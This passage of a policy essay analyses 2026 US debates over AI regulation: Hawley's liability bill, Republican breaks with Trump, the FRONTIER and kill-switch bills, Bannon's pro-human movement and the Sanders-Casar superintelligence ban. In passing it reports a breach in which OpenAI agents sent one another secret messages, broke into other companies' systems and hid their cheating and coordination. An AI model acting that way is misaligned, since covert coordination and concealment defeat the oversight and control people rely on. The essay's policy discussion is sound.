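Liability has an advantage over licensing because Congress does not have to decide in advance which tests a safe model must pass. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers itself, and so do its insurers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at the hearing that courts could apply existing liability principles to AI. He urged Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He also warned that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

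Liability is much less useful against the catastrophe that Hawley's letter describes. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster ten times larger than one that would already bankrupt it, and nobody would be left to sue if AI killed everyone. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, proposed rules that address this danger more directly. He wanted the law to require evaluations of models during development and internal use, and to make companies keep the written reasoning that agents produce as they work, so that investigators can follow what they did.

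The other Republicans at the hearing gave Hawley little help. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must keep developing AI to avoid falling behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida was more open, asking the witnesses about fraud, harm to children and ways to make companies report incidents. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reports that the praise came from Democrats, and that Politico saw the hearing as a sign that Hawley was rebuilding alliances on technology that had frayed after he voted against certifying the 2020 election. Those alliances will matter more from January, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees and Hawley loses his subcommittee chair.

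### Republicans who reject the word "hoax"

More Republicans in Congress agree with Hawley that the danger is real than agree with him on what to do about it. In the week of Trump's "hoax" posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk", in which AI could become something like an independent species and no longer work for people. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually stays close to Trump, said he did not consider the concerns a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier".

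MS NOW did not poll all of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, so the figure cannot show how common these views are. It does show that an elected Republican could contradict Trump on AI in public, which few do on subjects he cares about. Some who did so still wanted little done about AI risk. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" as bluntly as anyone, but he told Roll Call that regulation should begin with the industry. He imagined a kind of Manhattan Project in which companies would work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then write some of the results into law. Tillis was also retiring, so he had less to fear from Trump's voters than colleagues seeking reelection.

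Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan and a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called for a slowdown, which was more than Tillis asked for. That put him on the third rung of the ladder, above every bill that Republicans had sponsored with Democrats. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who seized on AI would probably reach voters beyond their own base, which Rogers needed to do. But Rogers was a candidate and had no vote in Congress.

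The party's leaders did not go as far as Hawley. Mike Johnson defended Trump's "hoax" remark by narrowing it to mean that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". He favoured a voluntary framework and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." On 29 September he and Trump met AI executives behind closed doors, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to safety values, with layers of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation leaves a company free to back out, and Hawley wanted legislation to correct that weakness.

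After the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, proposed turning Trump's AI accord into law. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) wrote that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if it did this. His plan would let Republicans claim the issue and compete for voters' trust without disowning Trump. It would also concede nothing to those who want a halt, because the accord leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

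### The bipartisan bills

John Thune's testing bill with Amy Klobuchar has the most senior Republican support. It builds on an AI accountability bill they got through committee in the previous Congress. As of mid-September, they had not released the text, and Thune wondered whether it would gain traction. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Thune had said that "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a light touch and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak.

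The FRONTIER Act, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is more detailed. Large developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and managing the risks of their models, including any "catastrophic risk". In exchange, federal law would override state laws on AI development for three years. This gives Republicans who dislike having fifty sets of state rules a reason to vote for the bill. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the override because it would prevent states from imposing stricter rules during those three years. Trahan says the bill should be only a start. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. If Democrats pass something like her bill, they could claim credit for a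 law that a Republican helped write.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model, a power that Hawley's bill does not give the government. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in September, had a similar aim.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks this is the wrong focus. He told NBC News that AI had not reached the point of seizing computers on its own and resisting shutdown, and that he would rather have mandatory monitoring, Giella reported. A switch does depend on monitoring, because officials have to notice the danger in time to use it. It would also be least reliable in the case that worries Amodei most, a swarm of agents running on thousands of hijacked machines outside the developer's control. A bill from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat,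 would address part of this problem by directing the government's standards agency to write standards for tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and revoking their access to networks.

None of these bills would limit the speed of AI development, and all of them will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes, so Democrats will need Republican votes even if they have a majority. The Republicans who have signed on so far have agreed to testing, disclosure and emergency powers over individual models.

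### "Rent-seeking" and winning the race safely

Other Republicans doubt the AI companies' motives more than they fear their products. Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that the September warnings looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation wanted to keep competitors out. He added that people with families should not be building something that would kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell. He saw no need to slow down while China did not, but he wanted the companies' engineers to concentrate on safety.

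This repeats Sacks's charge of self-interest, but here we can check it against bills. The Risk Evaluation Act exempts every developer below its computing threshold, and the FRONTIER Act applies to large developers, so small competitors would avoid costs that their biggest rivals would bear. Hawley's liability bill would expose the leading companies to lawsuits, which they would be unlikely to lobby for. Scott's remark about families would be a good argument for a ban if the warnings were true.

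Cruz's views have had practical consequences because the Senate referred Hawley's bill to Cruz's committee. He does not oppose all legislation, and was helping with the Thune and Klobuchar bill while he criticised the companies. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving the House, took a similar distrust much further. He argued that technology executives write the laws that are supposed to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, and he looked instead to a future president and cabinet, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

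Moran is arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). His new fellow appears to be the first person a House member has hired directly to work only on AI. Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the dangers of advanced AI. The caucus is meant to reduce the most serious risks while keeping the United States competitive, and Whitesides says that choosing between doing nothing and banning AI is "a false choice". A caucus cannot pass bills or summon witnesses, but members of both parties can use it to agree on a bill before it reaches a committee.

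*Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, Moran's December essay for the news site Transformer, treats safety as part of the contest with China, which makes its case easier for a Republican to make than Hawley's. The argument has some merit, since a model that breaks into other companies' computers is a poor national asset, and testing might catch the fault before an enemy exploits it. It would be harder to apply if tests showed that the next American model was too dangerous to build while a Chinese company was close behind. Moran's kill switch could turn off a system that was already causing harm, but it would not help Congress decide whether to let the next training run begin.

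## Steve Bannon and the pro-human argument on the populist right

Moran wants safer AI so that America can win the race to build it, but Steve Bannon doubts that the country should let the people running that race finish it. Bannon was a White House strategist in Trump's first term and now hosts *War Room*, a podcast that urges its audience to pressure Republican politicians. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist* reports that he called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" while attacking the administration's plans to put billions into AI infrastructure.

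His associate Joe Allen uses more religious language. Allen set up lighting and sound for concerts until he lost his job to the pandemic in 2020, according to a profile in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *„Dolina Krzemowa buduje cyfrowego Antychrysta”. Kaznodzieja straszy AI* (2026), whose title begins "Silicon Valley is building a digital Antichrist". By July 2026 he had appeared on the cover of Time and had a growing following among Trump's supporters.

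Both men belong to a movement that calls itself pro-human. People on the left and right use the label for the view that AI must stay under human control and must not replace people.

### From human dignity to national restraint

The populist right's pro-human argument starts from the claim that human beings have a standing no machine can earn. Religious conservatives believe this standing comes from God, while others think it is part of human nature. Either way, it does not depend on superior intelligence, so a system that outperformed people at every task would still have no right to govern or replace them.

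Bannon and his allies accuse a small group of technology owners of trying to build such a system. In 2025 he called a group including Amodei, Musk and Altman the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" (Salon, 2025). Musk himself had used similar imagery in 2014, when he said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Much of the fear on the right concerns the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and its abilities grow out of control.

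The argument does not depend on whether these executives want to replace humanity, which is hard to know. Workers are just as badly off if a company replaces them only because its competitors are doing the same.

Bannon also objects on financial grounds, saying AI executives want to "socialize all the risk with the American people, including potential bailouts", as Shepard and Birnbaum reported. An economist could accept this without any religious premise, because someone who keeps the winnings from a gamble and passes on the losses will gamble too much. But a government could answer the complaint without slowing AI. In June 2026 Trump suggested making the public partners in AI companies, and Fortune (2026) attributed the idea partly to pressure from his own base, including the many *War Room* episodes attacking the industry. A public stake would share the gains, but it would not reduce the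 risk, and it would give the government a financial reason to keep the industry growing.

Finally, the nation must restrain the owners, because ordinary citizens cannot. On 9 September 2026 Allen debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before a hard-right audience in Dallas. Ben Smith (2026) reports in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that Allen called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said, "They’ve already broken out and invaded other companies." The comparison is crude, but it shifts the burden of proof. Someone who thinks a nation may turn away immigrants without proving each one dangerous can say the same of new AI systems. Under a testing law, by contrast, officials have to find the danger first.

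"Restrain" could still mean almost any demand on the ladder. A voter who accepts the whole argument might be satisfied with liability for developers, limits on chatbots for children and protection for truck drivers. But the claim about human standing does support a halt to superintelligence, which would be built to surpass people at nearly everything. It even supports a permanent ban, because someone who objects to being surpassed would still object if a superintelligence were proven safe.

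### What religious conservatives have added

Fortune (2026) reported in May that many religious Christians see AI as a "false god". To them, worshipping AI would be wrong whether or not it works. But believers can hold this view without wanting the government to shut AI down, and a church can warn its members against confiding in chatbots without taking a position on frontier AI.

Religious conservatives have also made the family part of the argument. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him from a March announcement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Toscano made this accusation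 against the government more than a year into Trump's second term.

The same announcement lists Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders among those who endorsed the movement's principles. They give the cause access to churches that a podcast host cannot. Evangelical Christians are a large part of the Republican base, and a Republican politician would find it harder to dismiss their leaders as agents of the left. However, the leaders' support is not evidence that churchgoers will base their votes on AI.

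### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Those principles appear in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which conservative, progressive and religious groups wrote together in a series of workshops and published in March. It has been signed by 908 people and 313 organisations. Besides Bannon, the signatories include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Labour unions and progressive groups also signed.

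Many of the 33 principles are fairly mild. They call for labels on AI-generated content, tests of chatbots for harm to mental health, and legal liability for developers. Others would restrict development itself:

- Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it.
- Highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control need review before development, by independent overseers who can prohibit them.
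- Companies must not design systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

The rule on superintelligence is a pause that would end if researchers reached a consensus and the public consented. It could last indefinitely, because either condition might never be met. This helps explain how people with such different views could sign the same text. Someone who fears loss of control can treat the prohibition as temporary, while someone who thinks superintelligence is an idol can plan never to consent.

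Review before development would cover unreleased models, such as the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face breach. The principle against self-improvement might restrict what companies do now, since AI already helps to build its successors. But a company could argue that the improvement is not autonomous because its engineers approve each step, and the Declaration does not settle the point.

The Declaration's passage on legal personhood shows where the coalition had to compromise. It opposes granting personhood to AI systems and adds that nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood", which implies that a machine could deserve it. A Christian who believes that only God confers this standing would presumably disagree, but people on both sides of that question can support the prohibition.

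The Declaration neither proposes a bill nor names an agency to enforce its principles, so signing it committed Bannon to little. His signature shows that he will endorse a conditional halt. His September speech gives a clearer idea of what he would ask a government to do.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, the Future of Life Institute brought several hundred people to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. Parents described harmful conversations their children had with chatbots before the children died by suicide, and other speakers discussed autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Sanders asked for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon followed him on stage and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk".

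Bannon wanted Trump to impose tougher restrictions on AI companies. He argued that Congress would take too long to pass a law slowing AI down, because the technology, its opportunities and what he called the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside" were all complicated. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

Bannon has a point about speed, since a president can sign an order in an afternoon. But an order must rest on powers that Congress has already granted, and AI companies would sue to block any order to stop training models. The next president could also revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back. Companies that expected this might wait out a pause instead of changing their plans. Bannon's approach also depends on persuading a president who had just called the danger a hoax.

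Bannon demanded that the United States "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him asking for "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology." His proposal goes further than the export controls in Trump's AI Action Plan. It also gives Republicans an answer to the objection that a pause would hand China the lead, because if a quarantine held China back, the United States could pause for longer without falling behind.

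A quarantine would only gain time, however, and it would give China a stronger reason to make its own advanced chips. It might also make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate. Washington could offer Beijing American chips in exchange for limits and inspections, but Bannon would withhold them unconditionally. A president could use a quarantine as pressure and relax it once China agreed to stop, but Bannon did not present it that way.

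His other demands also fall short of a halt. In May he and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed an open letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release, the second rung of the ladder. The Jerusalem Post reported that he has backed a proposal from Sanders and the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban the construction of new data centres. A ban would probably slow AI development, because training larger models takes more computing power, but companies could keep developing AI in the data centres they already have.

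### The 99 to 1 vote

The populist right has won one clear victory over the AI industry in the Senate. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a tax and spending bill that Trump championed. The moratorium passed the House before serious opposition formed, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The opponents included left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon.

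Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's first critics. On the last weekend of June she reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, who was leading the effort to pass it. The moratorium would last five years, and states could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses.

At eight on Monday morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, called Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. "We have to go in hard on this thing," he said, The Verge reported. Bannon had planned to cover the rest of the bill, and most people expected the moratorium to pass. On the show, Davis told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP.

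Late that night Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted in the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ in 99-1 Senate vote*. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 on Tuesday morning, with only Thom Tillis against, according to the U.S. Senate's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

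*Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* attributes Blackburn's reversal to a day of backlash driven mainly by Bannon and Davis, and the timing fits. But part of that account comes from Bannon himself, who benefits from seeming powerful. He and Davis were also pushing a senator who had opposed the moratorium from the start, and they had help from Republican governors, think tanks and more than 260 state legislators who wrote to Congress. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and worried that the moratorium would endanger broadband grants. Bannon's circle probably made compromise too politically risky for a wavering Republican, but it is much less likely to have changed the minds of the other 98 senators.

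The vote margin makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. MeriTalk noted that even Cruz voted to remove it, and once the compromise had collapsed, senators gained little by defending the moratorium. Those who feared superintelligence would have voted the same way as those who simply wanted to finish the bill.

Defending state laws is also very different from supporting a halt. Cantwell's examples of what states could do were fighting robocalls and deepfakes and writing rules for self-driving vehicles. She hoped for a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI, in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A senator could vote for the amendment and still want faster AI development. Removing a clause is also easier than passing a law. To win a halt, Bannon's allies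 would have to assemble a majority for a new federal power, hold it together against the industry, and get a president to sign the bill.

The moratorium's opponents won again that November, when its supporters tried to attach it to a defence bill. According to UnHerd (2025), the opponents included Bannon, Hawley, Senator Rand Paul and the governors of Florida, Arkansas and California. Trump responded with his December order against state AI laws. So Bannon's side had beaten the industry twice in Congress and then lost in the White House, which makes his preference for executive action look odd.

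### Breaking with Trump

The main objection to expecting much from the populist right is that its influence comes from Trump's voters, so it will not fight Trump. Davis seems to have understood this in 2025. He advised the president by text to stay neutral on the moratorium, which suggests he did not want to campaign against Trump's open opposition.

Bannon's record since September is mixed. He appeared beside Sanders a day after Trump had called opponents of AI traitors, and WHRO headlined his NPR interview that week *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). Bannon was more careful on stage, saying that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion of the president" and were trying to rise above partisanship. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI embarrassing, while Bannon asked Trump to act.

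He was treating AI as a contest for the president's attention. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, reports a similar view from January, when a White House correspondent told Bannon that four coalitions were competing to influence Trump and that three of them opposed the technology investors who wanted to go faster on AI. Someone who believes that has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump. But the strategy has produced little. In their May letter, the loyalists asked for mandatory approval of models, but Trump signed a voluntary review. Two weeks after Bannon demanded executive action at the Assembly, Trump announced an agreement with AI executives that was only "morally binding".

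Some of Trump's supporters were also hostile to the movement. *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized* (Sundance, 2026), a post on a pro-Trump blog, accused Obama, Musk and Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. In July, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported for Fox News that Humans First, a self-described conservative movement against data centres, had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats for its protests. Protesting alongside Greens gives Trump's defenders an easy way to discredit conservatives, even when their objections are sincere. The mixed list of signatures on the Declaration invites the same attack.

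The populist right has therefore shown that it will contradict Trump on AI, but not that it will punish him for ignoring its views. Bannon could punish him by backing a challenger to one of Trump's allies over AI, or by urging Republican senators to override a veto. He told Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that the right's publicised quarrels over its media stars were "all noise", and his interviewer understood him to be preparing for a bigger fight in the midterms. He may have more influence over the Republicans who want to succeed Trump than over Trump himself, because they will need his audience's votes and that audience will be less loyal to them.

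### Who would enforce a halt

The populist right distrusts federal agencies as well as technology companies. In 2017 Bannon listed the "deconstruction of the administrative state" among the Trump administration's aims. A halt would need officials who could inspect data centres, demand company records and shut down a forbidden training run. States could not do this alone, because a company barred from training a model in one state could train it in another.

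This distrust is a bigger problem for licensing than for a halt. To license frontier models, an agency would need a large expert staff with wide discretion, and the companies would have a strong incentive to win its favor. A rule against training runs above a fixed size would leave officials less to decide. They would mainly need to know where the largest concentrations of chips are and how their owners use them. Populists who fear regulatory capture could reasonably prefer the simpler rule, even though Bannon's letter asked for approval of models.

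The populist right also supports some uses of federal force. Allen's comparison of AI systems to illegal immigrants appeals to people who want federal officers to police a border, and Bannon's quarantine would need customs officers and investigators to stop chip smuggling. Both men seem comfortable with a strong government when it defends the nation against outsiders. They would prefer a halt run as a security measure by a president they trust to one run by a new regulatory commission. They might see the same powers as tyranny under a Democratic president.

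Some of the movement's potential supporters may still be out of reach. The day before the Assembly, Sundance predicted an AI-driven "October Surprise", a staged attack that politicians would use to expand the government. Advocates of a halt often expect that a frightening accident would win over the public. But a reader who believed this prediction would see such an accident as proof of the plot, and would trust the government less with the power to stop AI.

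## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the clearest demand for a halt from either party's coalition. It would permanently ban building superintelligence, stop work on the most advanced AI until a new cabinet department had rules in place, and imprison violators. The bill would give the federal government far more power over AI than Bannon's followers are likely to trust it with.

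Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the group of left-wing House Democrats. He and Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and introduced it on 23 September, the week of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They were responding to the Hugging Face breach and to similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. One message read, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The announcement also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

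Sanders and Casar also cite Meta's promise to "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate safely, and similar commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. They say the companies have done nothing meaningful to back these up. Each company currently decides when its promise applies, but the bill would give that decision to the government.

### What the bill would do

The pause would start at once. It would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's bill, so the pause would apply to many more models. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

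Companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. These rules would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

The ban on superintelligence has no end date. Unlike the prohibition in the Pro-Human Declaration, it also has no condition that would lift it, so Congress would have to repeal it even if there were strong evidence of safety. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

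A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The threat of prison could deter executives even where Hawley's fines and lawsuits would no longer deter them.

Finally, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

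### Would it ban an AI that only matches people?

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar published in September, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that definition, the bill would ban a model that could do the desk work of a competent lawyer, programmer, accountant and radiologist about as well as they can, but no better. Researchers would more often call such a model artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond it. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could arguably have gone after models that companies were already selling.

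The text they introduced three weeks later seems narrower. Stan describes it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. That ban would not cover the model in the example, though the pause still would if its developer had used enough computation.

Even the narrower wording does not specify which humans to compare the system with. A model might have broader knowledge of law, medicine and programming than nearly any one person and still do worse than a specialist in each field. Whether it beats people in "most domains" also depends on how finely one divides human work into domains.

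The second definition covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which avoids these comparisons. It is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test for the ability directly, and a model that has it might be able to hide it from testers.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. If the bill prohibits every system that can deceive people, it would affect current models immediately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the breach. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, and in the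 September summary the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Requiring developers to remove such abilities would be easier to comply with than a ban on every model that had them, if developers knew how to remove them reliably.

The department would enforce the ban with advice from a board of AI experts, so in practice its secretary, chosen by the president and subject to a Senate vote, would decide which systems were illegal. Courts could overrule the department, and American judges can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. An executive facing 20 years in prison would try that defence. The pause is legally safer because a developer can count computing operations before a training run begins.

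### From jobs and data centres to a ban

Sanders began with AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025 he told CNN that "you have got to slow this process down" and asked how people would feed their families or pay the rent if employers no longer needed them. RSN's *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development* quotes him complaining that Congress had not seriously discussed the question. The same month he became the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on new data centres. WCBM quoted him as saying this would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

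In March 2026 Sanders introduced the moratorium on AI data centre construction as a bill, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. The bill would stop construction until Congress passed national rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Its findings already included both the threat to jobs and the danger from AI itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", and his older remark about "summoning the demon".

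In June Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies into public ownership. A one-time tax on their stock would pay for a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the government holds for its citizens. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promised that the American people, "not oligarchs", would control AI's future.

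These proposals follow from ideas that Sanders has applied to banks and drug companies for decades. In his view, a few very rich, unelected people own a technology that could change everyone's life, and they will take most of the gains while workers bear most of the losses. He therefore thinks the public should decide what happens to the technology. Casar argues similarly, and wants Democrats to be "AI populists" who side with working people, many of whom, he says, know in their gut that AI will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, Politico).

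This argument supports a pause, because a legislature needs time to write rules and a company that keeps building could finish first. It doesn't support a permanent ban, because if private ownership is the problem, the government could tax the owners, buy them out, or build superintelligence itself and share the proceeds. The wealth fund was a step in that direction.

The ban follows from a separate concern, loss of control. A superintelligence that nobody could correct would be just as dangerous if the public owned it. Sanders moves easily between the two arguments because both are about control. He has long complained that citizens do not control the AI companies, and since the breach he has added that the companies do not control their AI. He told reporters that "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control," it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared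 the possible result to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic.

The economic argument still gives progressive politicians a reason to care about frontier AI before they accept any prediction about extinction. It could also divide the movement later. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, a progressive who mainly wanted public ownership might prefer nationalising it to banning it, and Sanders would have to choose between his June bill and his September one.

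### The treaty with China

Sanders asked Trump in September to negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He appealed to the president's vanity, calling him a great deal maker with a chance at "the deal of the century". Sanders (2026) wrote on Substack that his model was the nuclear arms agreement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s.

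That agreement eliminated a whole class of missiles, and each side let the other's inspectors in to check. It is a useful precedent because the two governments did not trust each other. Inspecting AI would be harder in some ways, because a missile is easy to recognise, while a data centre can train a forbidden model one month and run a bank's software the next. But the very large training runs that the bill would pause need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would at least know where to look.

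Trump told the United Nations that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he preferred to call it "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. So Sanders and Trump both tell voters that superintelligence is coming and matters more than anything else, but they want opposite responses to it.

The American pause would begin as soon as the bill became law, without waiting for China to agree to one. The new department would then work with the State Department on an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad. This is the most serious objection to the bill, especially to its permanent ban.

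The sponsors could point to export controls in reply. They could also argue that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it already had a department inspecting its own companies, since those inspectors would know what to ask for in China. None of this would help much if Beijing refused. A more cautious bill would start the pause immediately but let Congress review it after a year if China had not agreed to stop.

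Sanders's evidence for support within the industry has a related weakness. His office's announcement of the data-centre bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in favour of slowing down. Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei's condition was that other countries also slow down. An American law could bind the other American companies, but only a treaty could meet the rest of these conditions.

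### Two sponsors and a few endorsers

The Associated Press and Roll Call named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar when they reported the bill's introduction. Casar leads a caucus of dozens of House Democrats who share most of his economic views, so the short list suggests that even progressives were not ready to sponsor a ban. Sanders's earlier Senate bill on data centres also had no cosponsors four weeks after he introduced it, according to Legisletter's listing in late April.

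Adding their name to a bill takes politicians little work, so it is informative when they don't. But Sanders and Casar published their text six weeks before an election, and some colleagues may have wanted time to read it. A joint pause with China attracted more Democrats. In the same week, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to consider one, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Asking the president to negotiate commits those senators to much less than voting to stop American companies first.

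Some of the endorsements came from people inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), carrying AP reporting, said that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some people who understand the technology want to stop it, but a handful of signatures is not evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

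Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, did not support the bill, even though he had already called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### The national emergency speech

On 2 December, a month after the midterms, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The phrase had no legal force because only a president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Doing so would let him use special powers that Congress has already written into law. Sanders was asking Congress to act, whereas Bannon had asked the president for executive action.

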